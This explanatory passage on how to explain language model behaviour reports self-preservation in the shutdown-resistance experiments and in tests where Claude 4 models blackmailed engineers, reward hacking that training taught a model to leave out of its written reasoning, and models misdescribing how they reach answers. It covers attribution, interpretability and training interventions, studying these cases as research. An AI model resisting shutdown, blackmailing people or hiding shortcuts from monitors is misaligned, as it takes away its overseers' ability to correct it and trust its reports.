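Ku and colleagues begin their computational-level account of language models with the training objective, because it is the part that people understand best. Developers first train these models mainly to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. This training should make a model more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29. When they asked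 it to decode messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time if it was an unlikely string of words.

Predicting this pattern did not require looking inside GPT-4. The explanation combines what the developers wanted the model to do with how training shaped it, but leaves out the steps GPT-4 takes to count and where it goes wrong with 29. Ku and colleagues also presume, but do not demonstrate, the proposed reason for the difference, which is that 30 appears more often in ordinary writing.

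Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers know how the hardware works, which matrix multiplications the software performs, and which objective the developers set. This knowledge might seem to cover all three levels, but models keep turning out to have abilities that researchers failed to predict from it. The levels are more helpful when applied to a particular behaviour. "It predicts the next word" is true of everything a language model does after this initial training, so it doesn't distinguish how the model counts letters from how it translates French.

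He and colleagues do this for deception. At the computational level, they ask what would count as lying in an AI system, what the deception achieves, and which inputs and internal states lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they ask which layers and units are responsible, and whether these are concentrated or spread throughout the network. In 2024 they judged that most interpretability research was about implementation and that the computational level, perhaps the primary one, was relatively neglected.

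Researchers do not agree about where the levels lie in a network. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, while Zednik counts a network's internal variables as part of the algorithm and reserves implementation for the hardware. The choice is partly a convention, but it means that two researchers describing the same circuit may disagree about whether they are answering a "how" question or a "where" question.

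A dispute in linguistics shows why the levels need to be kept separate. Some linguists use language models to measure surprisal, or how unexpected a word is in its context, and compare it with data on how people process language. They often regard surprisal as a computational-level theory, which makes no claim about the steps people go through. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* objects that anyone who chooses a model because its surprisal values best fit the human data has already selected a particular algorithm. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which defends the value of language models for linguistics, reports a related worry among several commentators that a model could match human behaviour at the computational level without using anything like the human algorithm.

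### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A simple sum shows how large the gap between function and algorithm can be. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an investigation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Its training was on text, and nobody had given it a procedure for addition. The model might have memorised the answers to a great many sums, or it might have learned the longhand method that children learn in school. The researchers instead found two paths that work in parallel:

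1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path determines the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, much as if the model were looking up $6+9$ in a memorised table.
3. The model combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

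To find out what each feature responded to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then tested the last-digit feature in an unexpected context, with the model completing a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, which matches the last digit of $9+9=18$. This is strong evidence that the feature helps to set the last digit. The evidence for the full account is weaker, since Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

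The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the schoolbook method, and the researchers found no sign of it in the circuit.

The circuit partly explains how the model produces its answer. It also helps explain what triggers that answer, because it shows which aspects of the input affect which part of the output. For example, it suggests that changing 59 to 58 would change the last digit but hardly affect the rough estimate.

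The model's own description seems to be false as an answer to the how-question, but it is a good answer to the question of why 95 is correct:

$$36+59=(30+50)+(6+9)=80+15=95.$$

A pupil who gave this description would have justified the result, and someone who only wanted to check the sum would need nothing else. The circuit would help that person less, because they have no reason to trust a feature for sums near 92. So the description may be adequate for a user with a homework problem but misleading for an engineer who wants to know where the model will make mistakes.

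Neither account explains why training produced parallel paths instead of carrying. Anthropic suggests the two accounts differ because the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without that guidance. This explanation concerns training, and it is still a conjecture. One example also cannot show how often models misdescribe themselves.

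The two accounts also leave out the purpose of the addition, which varies. When a user asks for a sum, the addition provides the answer. In the journal reference, the same last-digit feature helps to predict a year. The researchers also found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped to predict the minute when a measurement ended. Someone who examined only the feature could not tell which purpose it was serving.

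### Whether enough detail answers every "why"

One could object that a complete answer to how a network works would also answer why it acts as it does. If we knew every step from input to output, we could work out which parts of the input made the difference. If we knew every adjustment during training, we would know how the behaviour arose, and if we also knew how people use the outputs, we would know what the behaviour achieves. Mayr thinks scientists would probably all accept that every past biological event has a causal explanation, and there is no reason to think that networks are different.

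The standard reply is that many mechanisms can carry out one function. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that evaluate expressions such as $5-((2-3)+7)$, reading from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before using its result:

$$2-3=-1,\qquad -1+7=6,\qquad 5-6=-1.$$

Or it could keep a running total, reversing plus and minus signs where the brackets require it:

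$$5-2=3,\qquad 3+3=6,\qquad 6-7=-1.$$

Both methods give the same final answer, but just after reading the 3, a network that finishes each bracket should be holding $-1$ and a network that keeps a running total should be holding 6. The researchers trained probes to read these intermediate values from the networks' activations, and the results were closer to the running total. This finding shows how these networks work. If the researchers had found the other method instead, the reason $-1$ is the right answer and the purpose of a network that evaluates expressions would have been the same.

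An explanation at Marr's computational level can therefore hold for many systems. Arithmetic explains why the order of the goods does not affect the total at any properly working cash register. A description of the gears in one register would explain this only for that register, and would include many irrelevant details. The bank's complete file of parameters and operations has the same fault to an extreme degree.

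This reply shows that an account of one mechanism lacks generality, but that is not quite enough. The refused applicant is asking about one network on one occasion, and does not care whether other networks would produce the same result by a different mechanism. The objection is largely correct for questions about triggers. Someone who understood every step from the application to the 0.794 could say which facts about the applicant made the difference, once they knew which alternative the applicant had in mind.

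The objection fails for function and for training, because one mechanism can also have many functions and many histories. Suppose the bank gives an exact copy of its network to a charity, which uses the scores to find people who need help with their debts. Every internal step is the same, but a high score now gets someone help instead of a refusal. The copy also has a different history, since the charity never trained it. Even a complete description of the parameters and activations would not reveal either difference. If we widen "how" to include the training data, the developers' decisions and what people do with the scores, every why-question about function or training becomes a how-question, but the engineers would still have to look for those facts outside the network.

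## Explaining an action by goals and reasons

When a bank clerk refuses a loan, we may explain the refusal by saying that the clerk wanted to protect the bank and believed the applicant would not repay. Together, this desire and belief make the refusal sensible. We are asking for the same kind of explanation when we ask what goal or reason lay behind a chatbot's refusal to advertise bleach and ammonia. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can have beliefs and desires, and about what evidence would show which ones it has.

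### The intentional stance

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways for someone trying to beat a computer at chess to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player traces the effects of electricity through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that the machine runs it correctly, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. So the player may do best to take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational opponent that has information about the board and wants to win, and asking what its best move would be.

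Dennett (1981) describes the procedure in *True Believers*. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. If we credit the chatbot with the goal of protecting people from poisoning and the belief that the mixture gives off toxic gas, we would expect it to refuse the same advertisement in French but help write a leaflet that warns cleaners never to combine bleach and ammonia. If those two words merely triggered a refusal, it would refuse the leaflet too, and the explanation by goals would be wrong.

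Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the full sense. This seems to count far too many things as believers. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new power to predict, since we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs to fit.

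A thermostat is a harder case. Dennett is willing to grant it a few belief-like states, but points out that the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank, so very little about it makes those states about temperature. A device that could also see people shivering, infer from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer would be useless for almost any other job. We would therefore have much better grounds for saying that it has beliefs about heat.

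Dennett argues that the intentional stance is useful even to observers who can follow the mechanism. He imagines Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 shares. But if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss a real pattern in human affairs.

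A more serious difficulty is that different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action. Dennett observes that when our predictions about someone fail, we first revise our view of what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they are rational. This is often reasonable, but an observer who is free to adjust both beliefs and goals can make sense of almost any single action. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may occasionally do equally well, and thinks that no further fact then determines which is correct. This is unsatisfying for people who have to decide whether to trust an AI system.

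### A log of beliefs and goals

With a neural network, we can look at internal states as well as behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using both to find a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A system can have different attitudes to it, such as believing it, wanting it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or thinking it 50% likely, and these lead to different actions.

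Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", which would record an AI system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. An extended version would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, showing the system's reasons.

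Knowing which concepts are active in a network would not be enough to explain its actions by goals and reasons. As Chalmers points out, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". We also need to know which proposition the system represents and what attitude it has toward that proposition. For example, a regulator examining a bank's network would want to know whether the network only believes that banks often deny loans to members of some group or has this as a goal.

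Chalmers uses two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what an internal state represents. The information principle concerns what the state correlates with, and the use principle concerns how it affects later processing and behaviour. One of the best examples of using both is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes to detect from its activations whether, say, a black piece was on a certain square. When researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited the altered board better than the real one. This is fairly strong evidence that the network has something like a belief about the board. It doesn't give us a comparable way to identify a goal, and Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

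Chalmers argues that we can define broader, "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind, so we can use them to explain a network's actions even if it cannot literally believe or want anything. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target. A description of the algorithm alone might predict what a system does, but Chalmers thinks it would not explain why the system does it and would miss generalisations that hold across different algorithms. Generalised attitudes seem a sensible way to avoid an argument about consciousness, but using them makes it more important to say exactly which states count as belief-like.

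### Belief or working assumption

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current techniques cannot do this. They start from a standard list of conditions for calling internal states beliefs. The states should be mostly true and coherent, occur across many subjects, and guide what the system does. Researchers usually check these conditions with probes, for example by using one to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

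However, a state other than belief could meet the same conditions. Philosophers say that someone *accepts* a claim if they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. For example, a loan officer might doubt an applicant's stated income but use it anyway because the bank's rules require officers to rely on the form. The officer's acceptance guides action and has to fit with other assumptions, just as a belief would, but acceptance and belief change for different reasons. If the officer had to cover any loss personally, they might stop relying on the figure even though they had learned nothing new about the applicant. Someone who believed the figure would keep relying on it when the stakes rose, but would change their mind if a payslip contradicted it.

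To tell belief from acceptance, one has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what the system does. A probe for truth doesn't do this. Friedman and Duede think even designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research project in itself.

Friedman and Duede find a similar problem with intentions. They discuss a study by Williams in which a model writing a rhyming couplet has apparently settled on "hat" as its last word, but the alternative "cat" still influences how it writes the line. Williams takes this as a sign that the model is not committed to its plan as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan while keeping a fallback open. The same internal finding fits both readings, and they suspect that choosing between them would require seeing how the model behaves in a richer environment.

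They propose instead to begin with behaviour across many contexts. For a language model, they suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the type of request, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can still see. They use an example from neuroscience to show why this approach should guide research on mechanisms. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Scientists first studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The scientists learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

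Chalmers wrote before Friedman and Duede, but his work suggests a reply to them. Thought logging doesn't have to rely on probes, and it can also use facts about a network's inputs, outputs, history and environment. A defender of thought logging could therefore run the experiments that Friedman and Duede recommend while recording the activations. If a state persisted when the stakes rose but changed with the evidence, the defender could log it as a belief.

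Friedman and Duede worry that a probe for truth may instead detect something close to it, such as what people widely believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) partly addresses this worry by finding that a probe for whether people of an earlier era believed a statement detects something nearly unrelated to what the truth probe detects. But the paper acknowledges that its truth probe may still track how coherent or likely a statement is, and it doesn't attempt to separate belief from acceptance.

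The defender can add that behaviour is ambiguous too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a system may act differently when it detects an observer, and they accept that work on mechanisms may produce important results. Their objection succeeds against anyone who infers a belief from a probe alone, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is useless once behavioural tests are in place. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether behavioural tests or internal evidence should come first.

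### Why some models resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could continue. A natural goal-based explanation is that these models wanted to survive.

Google DeepMind researchers tested this explanation in a similar environment, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down, and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times:

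- With no advance instruction about shutdowns, the model complied in 7% of runs.
- When the instructions warned that a shutdown message might appear and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%.
- When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it rose to 100%.
- It stayed at 100% when the researchers added that a newer model would replace this one, which they would wipe.
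- It was also 100% under the original instructions if the shutdown came only after the model had handed in its answers.

The prioritised instructions also removed the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the models had resisted because the earlier instructions had not made clear whether the maths or the shutdown took priority.

One can check this by setting out what several possible motives would lead us to expect:

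| Supposed motive | Task unfinished, priority unclear | Priority clear, model to be wiped | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| To survive at any cost | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| To survive, unless clearly told otherwise | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| To finish the task, unless clearly told otherwise | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| To solve a puzzle that seems to include the shutdown message | Resists | Complies, if the wording dispels the idea | Complies |
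| *Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance* | *7%* | *100%* | *100%* |

The results are strong evidence against a drive to survive at any cost, but they are consistent with the other three motives. The researchers say that a mild preference for survival remains possible. Distinguishing this preference from the wish to finish a task would require testing a model that has no task left to finish and no clear order to obey.

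Even the case against a strong survival drive depends on what the model believed. Gemini often wrote that it might be in a simulation. If it did not believe that anyone would really wipe it, it could have complied even with a strong drive to survive. This is the problem with the intentional stance again, since we can keep attributing the same goal to the model by changing the belief we attribute to it.

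Besides stating what had priority, the clearer instructions told Gemini to keep asking for problems. Earlier, it had sometimes stopped doing anything after the shutdown message because it thought this was how to accept shutdown, and the researchers had counted these runs as non-compliant. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from correcting this misunderstanding in a model that was already trying to comply.

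Palisade's larger study gives reason to doubt that unclear instructions fully explain why models resist shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, varying how strong and clear the shutdown instruction was and where it appeared. Resistance differed greatly between models, and some resisted in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96–98%) despite explicit instructions not to interfere with the shutdown. Models were also consistently less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because models are supposed to give the system prompt more authority.

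The two teams disagree less than it may seem, because neither explains the resistance by a survival drive. Schlatter and colleagues describe the models as resisting in order to complete the task. The teams differ over how far clear instructions solve the problem. When DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment, those instructions worked less well than DeepMind's. The researchers took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. That seems right, but it also weakens "unclear instructions" as an explanation. If one can only tell which instructions were clear enough by seeing which ones worked, the explanation doesn't predict much.

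A model's wish to finish the task may also be a concern, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. A model with no attachment to its own existence could therefore still resist shutdown in many settings. Better instructions may be enough if the model takes on the goal from its instructions, but they may not be if it carries a general drive to finish tasks from one setting to another. Neither set of experiments establishes which is the case.

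Research on models that cheat at tasks faces a similar problem. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, considers whether a general tendency to bluff could explain why rates of bad behaviour are correlated across tasks. But it notes that there could be another common cause, such as the developer's priorities.

### What a model's own account is worth

DeepMind's researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When the model had no advance instructions about shutdowns, the reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions had told it to allow the shutdown, the figure was 89%, although there were far fewer non-compliant runs. This supports the idea that Gemini interpreted the situation as a puzzle, provided that its written reasoning reflects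 why it acted as it did.

Written reasoning is attractive because, as Chalmers says, it comes already interpreted. Some of its sentences state goals and probabilities, so at best it would be a thought log that the model writes itself. But it can leave out important attitudes, and it can be false. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that models often misstate the reasons for their answers. A language model that scored loan applications might refuse someone because of their address but write only that their income was too low.

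The timing of a model's account also matters. Claude's schoolbook description of how it added 36 and 59 came after the answer, so it could not have influenced it. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can influence the answer, and researchers can test whether it does by changing the text. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of flaw into the reasoning of thirteen models on maths problems. Arithmetic errors cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60% but did much less harm to larger ones. Unnecessary steps had little effect on any model, reducing accuracy by 0–6% even in the smallest.

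By Woodward's test, the written steps clearly helped cause the small models' answers. The results for larger models are harder to interpret because these models may have read the faulty step and corrected it, or they may have computed the answer without relying on the text. Only the second possibility would make the written reasoning a poor guide to how they reached the answer. Even if every written step affects the answer, the text may omit why the model took each step rather than another.

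Training can make such omissions more common. Developers often reward models for solutions that pass automatic checks, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If training also puts pressure on the written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

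If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google compares this with a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This is one small run, but the comparison makes it much more informative than a before-and-after figure alone.

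At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. So an admission in the written reasoning can be good evidence of what a model is doing, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is doing nothing wrong. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant test did not yet exist. This ability makes the lack of an admission even less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model hides its reasons.

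Gemini's remarks about a puzzle in the shutdown experiments are admissions of this kind, so they deserve some weight. But the effect of the clearer instructions is better evidence that survival at any cost was not Gemini's goal, because this evidence does not depend on Gemini describing its own reasons correctly.

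## Explaining a behaviour by its training

The shutdown experiments tested finished models, so they could not show how training had made those models resist shutdown. Most interpretability research also studies models only after training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, criticised this habit in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, and has repeated the criticism since.

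### Leftovers and side effects

Saphra thinks that people easily invent a pleasing cause or purpose for whatever they observe, and that researchers do the same with neural networks. Saphra's example is a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest. Evolutionary theory suggests that the bird is being tricked, but for centuries Europeans thought it was glad to feed a guest.

A structure can exist in a trained network without doing anything useful. Some structures may be leftovers, like the human tailbone, that had a function early in training and then lost it. Others may be side effects that never had one. Both are plausible because networks change a great deal as they learn. Language models at first learn little more than which words tend to follow which, and pick up grammar later, so a structure that was useful early in training may do nothing by the end.

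Experiments on the finished model help, but Saphra doubts that they are enough. Switching off a neuron may put the network into a state it never met in training, making it behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the neuron's usual function. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra imagines a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron might be responsible for French, or it might just interact strongly with many other parts of the model. Saphra concludes that explaining a model from its final state alone may produce a just-so story.

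The best evidence for this comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, performance improved. *Position* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, cites a later study that explained this by showing that the neurons are a remnant of early training. The neurons really did respond to cats, so more careful recordings of their activity would not have corrected the natural but mistaken inference that the network needed them to recognise cats.

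### Text classifiers in two clusters

Saphra had to avoid the same mistake in a study of text classifiers, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The researchers further trained many copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. The training runs differed only in a random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting values of the last layer. Some of the resulting models tended to classify one sentence as following from the other whenever the two shared their words, while others took account of sentence structure.

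To see how the models were related, the researchers blended the parameters of two models at a time,

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B ,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and measured the error of each blend. The error stayed low between models with the same strategy but rose between models with different ones, as if the two groups lay in separate valleys with a ridge between them. The researchers suspected that a run could get trapped in one valley, which would explain why the same data produced different strategies.

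However, the word-matching models might still have been moving slowly towards the better group. A single snapshot cannot show whether a model is slow or trapped, so the researchers looked at checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on a related task of spotting duplicate questions. Some models near the edge of the poorer group drifted towards the better one, but those near the poorer group's centre moved even closer to that centre. Slowness therefore explains some of the word-matching models but not others. A trapped model might still escape after much longer training, though the trend was in the opposite direction.

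### Following features through training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, followed features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints from step 0, when the parameters were still random, to step 143,000 (a step is one update of the parameters). They trained a "crosscoder", which uses one list of features for all the checkpoints and shows how strong each feature is at each of them. Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would have produced 32 lists whose features were hard to match.

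Some features that respond to particular words were present at training step 0 and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Features that respond to the previous word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help to continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, as judged by another language model on 100 features. The correlation was moderate ($r=0.309$), so peak time accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in complexity.

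The features at step 0 support Saphra's warning, because anyone who found one in the finished model could easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

Ge and colleagues also removed features to see which ones mattered. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore the smaller model's choice of verb at checkpoints throughout training. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The removals show what the model relied on at each checkpoint, but not whether the earlier features caused the later ones to form.

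### Which examples were responsible

A timeline of features also does not show which texts the model learned them from. Training-data attribution tries to answer this. Ideally, one would remove an example from the data, train the model again and compare the outputs, but doing this for every example would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore estimate the result, most often with influence functions, which Barez and colleagues derive in four steps:

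1. Training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average error over $n$ examples.
2. We give one example, $z$, a little extra weight, which slightly shifts the best parameters.
3. Calculus gives the rate of this shift as $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the error on $z$ changes with each parameter. $H$ describes how steeply the average error curves around $\theta^*$, and where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place.
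4. We multiply by $\nabla f$, which shows how the output $f$ changes with each parameter.

The influence of $z$ on the output is therefore

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*),$$

and removing $z$ should change the output by about $-I(z)/n$.

Suppose a bank calculates risk as $wx$, where $x$ is the number of payments someone has missed and $w$ is the only parameter. It trains on three past borrowers, with $y=1$ for those who defaulted and $y=0$ for those who repaid, and measures error as $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The best value of $w$ is 0.5, so a new applicant who has missed one payment gets a score of 0.5. For this applicant, $\nabla f=1$. The average of $x^2$ over the three borrowers gives $H=2$.

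| Borrower | $x$ | $y$ | $\nabla L=(wx-y)x$ | $I$ | Estimated change if removed | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.083 | +0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.083 | −0.1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on B, who defaulted, raised the applicant's score, while training on A, who repaid, lowered it. C had no influence because $w=0.5$ already predicts C's default exactly. The estimates for A and B are a sixth too small because the method treats removing a third of the data as a tiny change.

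The applicant scored 0.5 because of the missed payment and would have scored 0 without it. A and B explain why the bank adds 0.5 for a missed payment rather than 0.4 or 0.6. If the bank had recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant could challenge it, but that would not change what the bank learned from A and B.

Large networks are much harder to handle because their parameters are rarely at an exact minimum and, for a billion parameters, $H$ would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The TracIn method avoids $H$. At each of several checkpoints, it multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the test case and by the size of the training step, then adds up the results. The results at individual checkpoints also show when in training the example mattered.

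Influence functions can find training examples that a search for matching text would miss because the examples share no wording with the output. Barez and colleagues describe a model translating a passage about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese. The influential examples they show are English sentences about a pop star's career, paired with Chinese translations.

It is unclear how far to trust such scores for large language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods do worse than BM25, a simple search for shared words, on some benchmarks and better on others. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because it shares some feature with the output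 other than the one of interest. For instance, an example may score highly for a rude reply about football because it is about football, even though it is not rude. Researchers can check the scores by retraining the model, but this took about 5,700 GPU-hours (almost eight months on a single GPU) in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

The question is also ambiguous, because data that a model sees late in training usually affects it more. Biderman and colleagues therefore distinguish an example's contribution to a particular training run from its average contribution across runs with the data reshuffled. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. A and B have the same influence in any order only because the bank's tiny model always reaches the same minimum.

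### Changing the training

Developers can sometimes trace a model's habit to its training without scoring individual examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT became fond of mentioning goblins. Its use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with or without an instruction to be nerdy. OpenAI thinks it spread partly because developers reused the model's own answers as training data.

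This account is convincing, but it rests mostly on observation. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it does not report a training run that differed only in the reward. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this change removed a trigger from an already trained model.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran the missing kind of experiment on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. They altered the training data for 5% of prompts so that the preferred answers showed a chosen trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. This produced each of the five traits they tried. A small share of the data can therefore cause such a habit, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but does not establish what happened in GPT-5.1.

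Changing the training can also help decide between rival explanations. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training might have done so, or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

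Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. They conclude that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible for the misconduct.

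The results fit this conclusion but do not prove it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail even if a badly designed reward had caused it. A better reason to doubt the other two explanations is that behaviour kept improving during later reinforcement learning, even in the model trained without the new data.

Interventions can also test whether an internal structure gave rise to an ability. Induction heads are attention components that continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting C after "A B C A B". Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues in which these heads formed in the same short period as a sharp improvement in models' use of earlier text. Because something else could have caused both, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form within a single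 layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. These results are much stronger evidence than the shared timing.

### Origin and present computation

Even a well-tested account of where a behaviour came from does not show how the model now produces it. The text classifiers all learned from the same data, but some matched words while others used sentence structure, so a list of influential examples might not reveal which strategy a given model uses. Barez and colleagues also report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change as training continues, even when the algorithm stays the same. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins identifies a reward, but not the features or circuits that now make the model choose the word.

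Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions as well as observation, and that some claims need no training history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. Likewise, researchers can establish from a finished model that a neuron responds to a certain property, or that some information is still accessible inside the model. Saphra's modest practical proposal is therefore that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints and see whether their interpretation still makes sense.

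The concession should probably extend to some claims about mechanisms. OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit still worked after researchers removed the rest of the model, so there is little reason to worry, as with the French neuron, that it might only interact with whatever actually produces the behaviour. OpenAI could show what the circuit does without knowing how it formed.

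## What each technique leaves out

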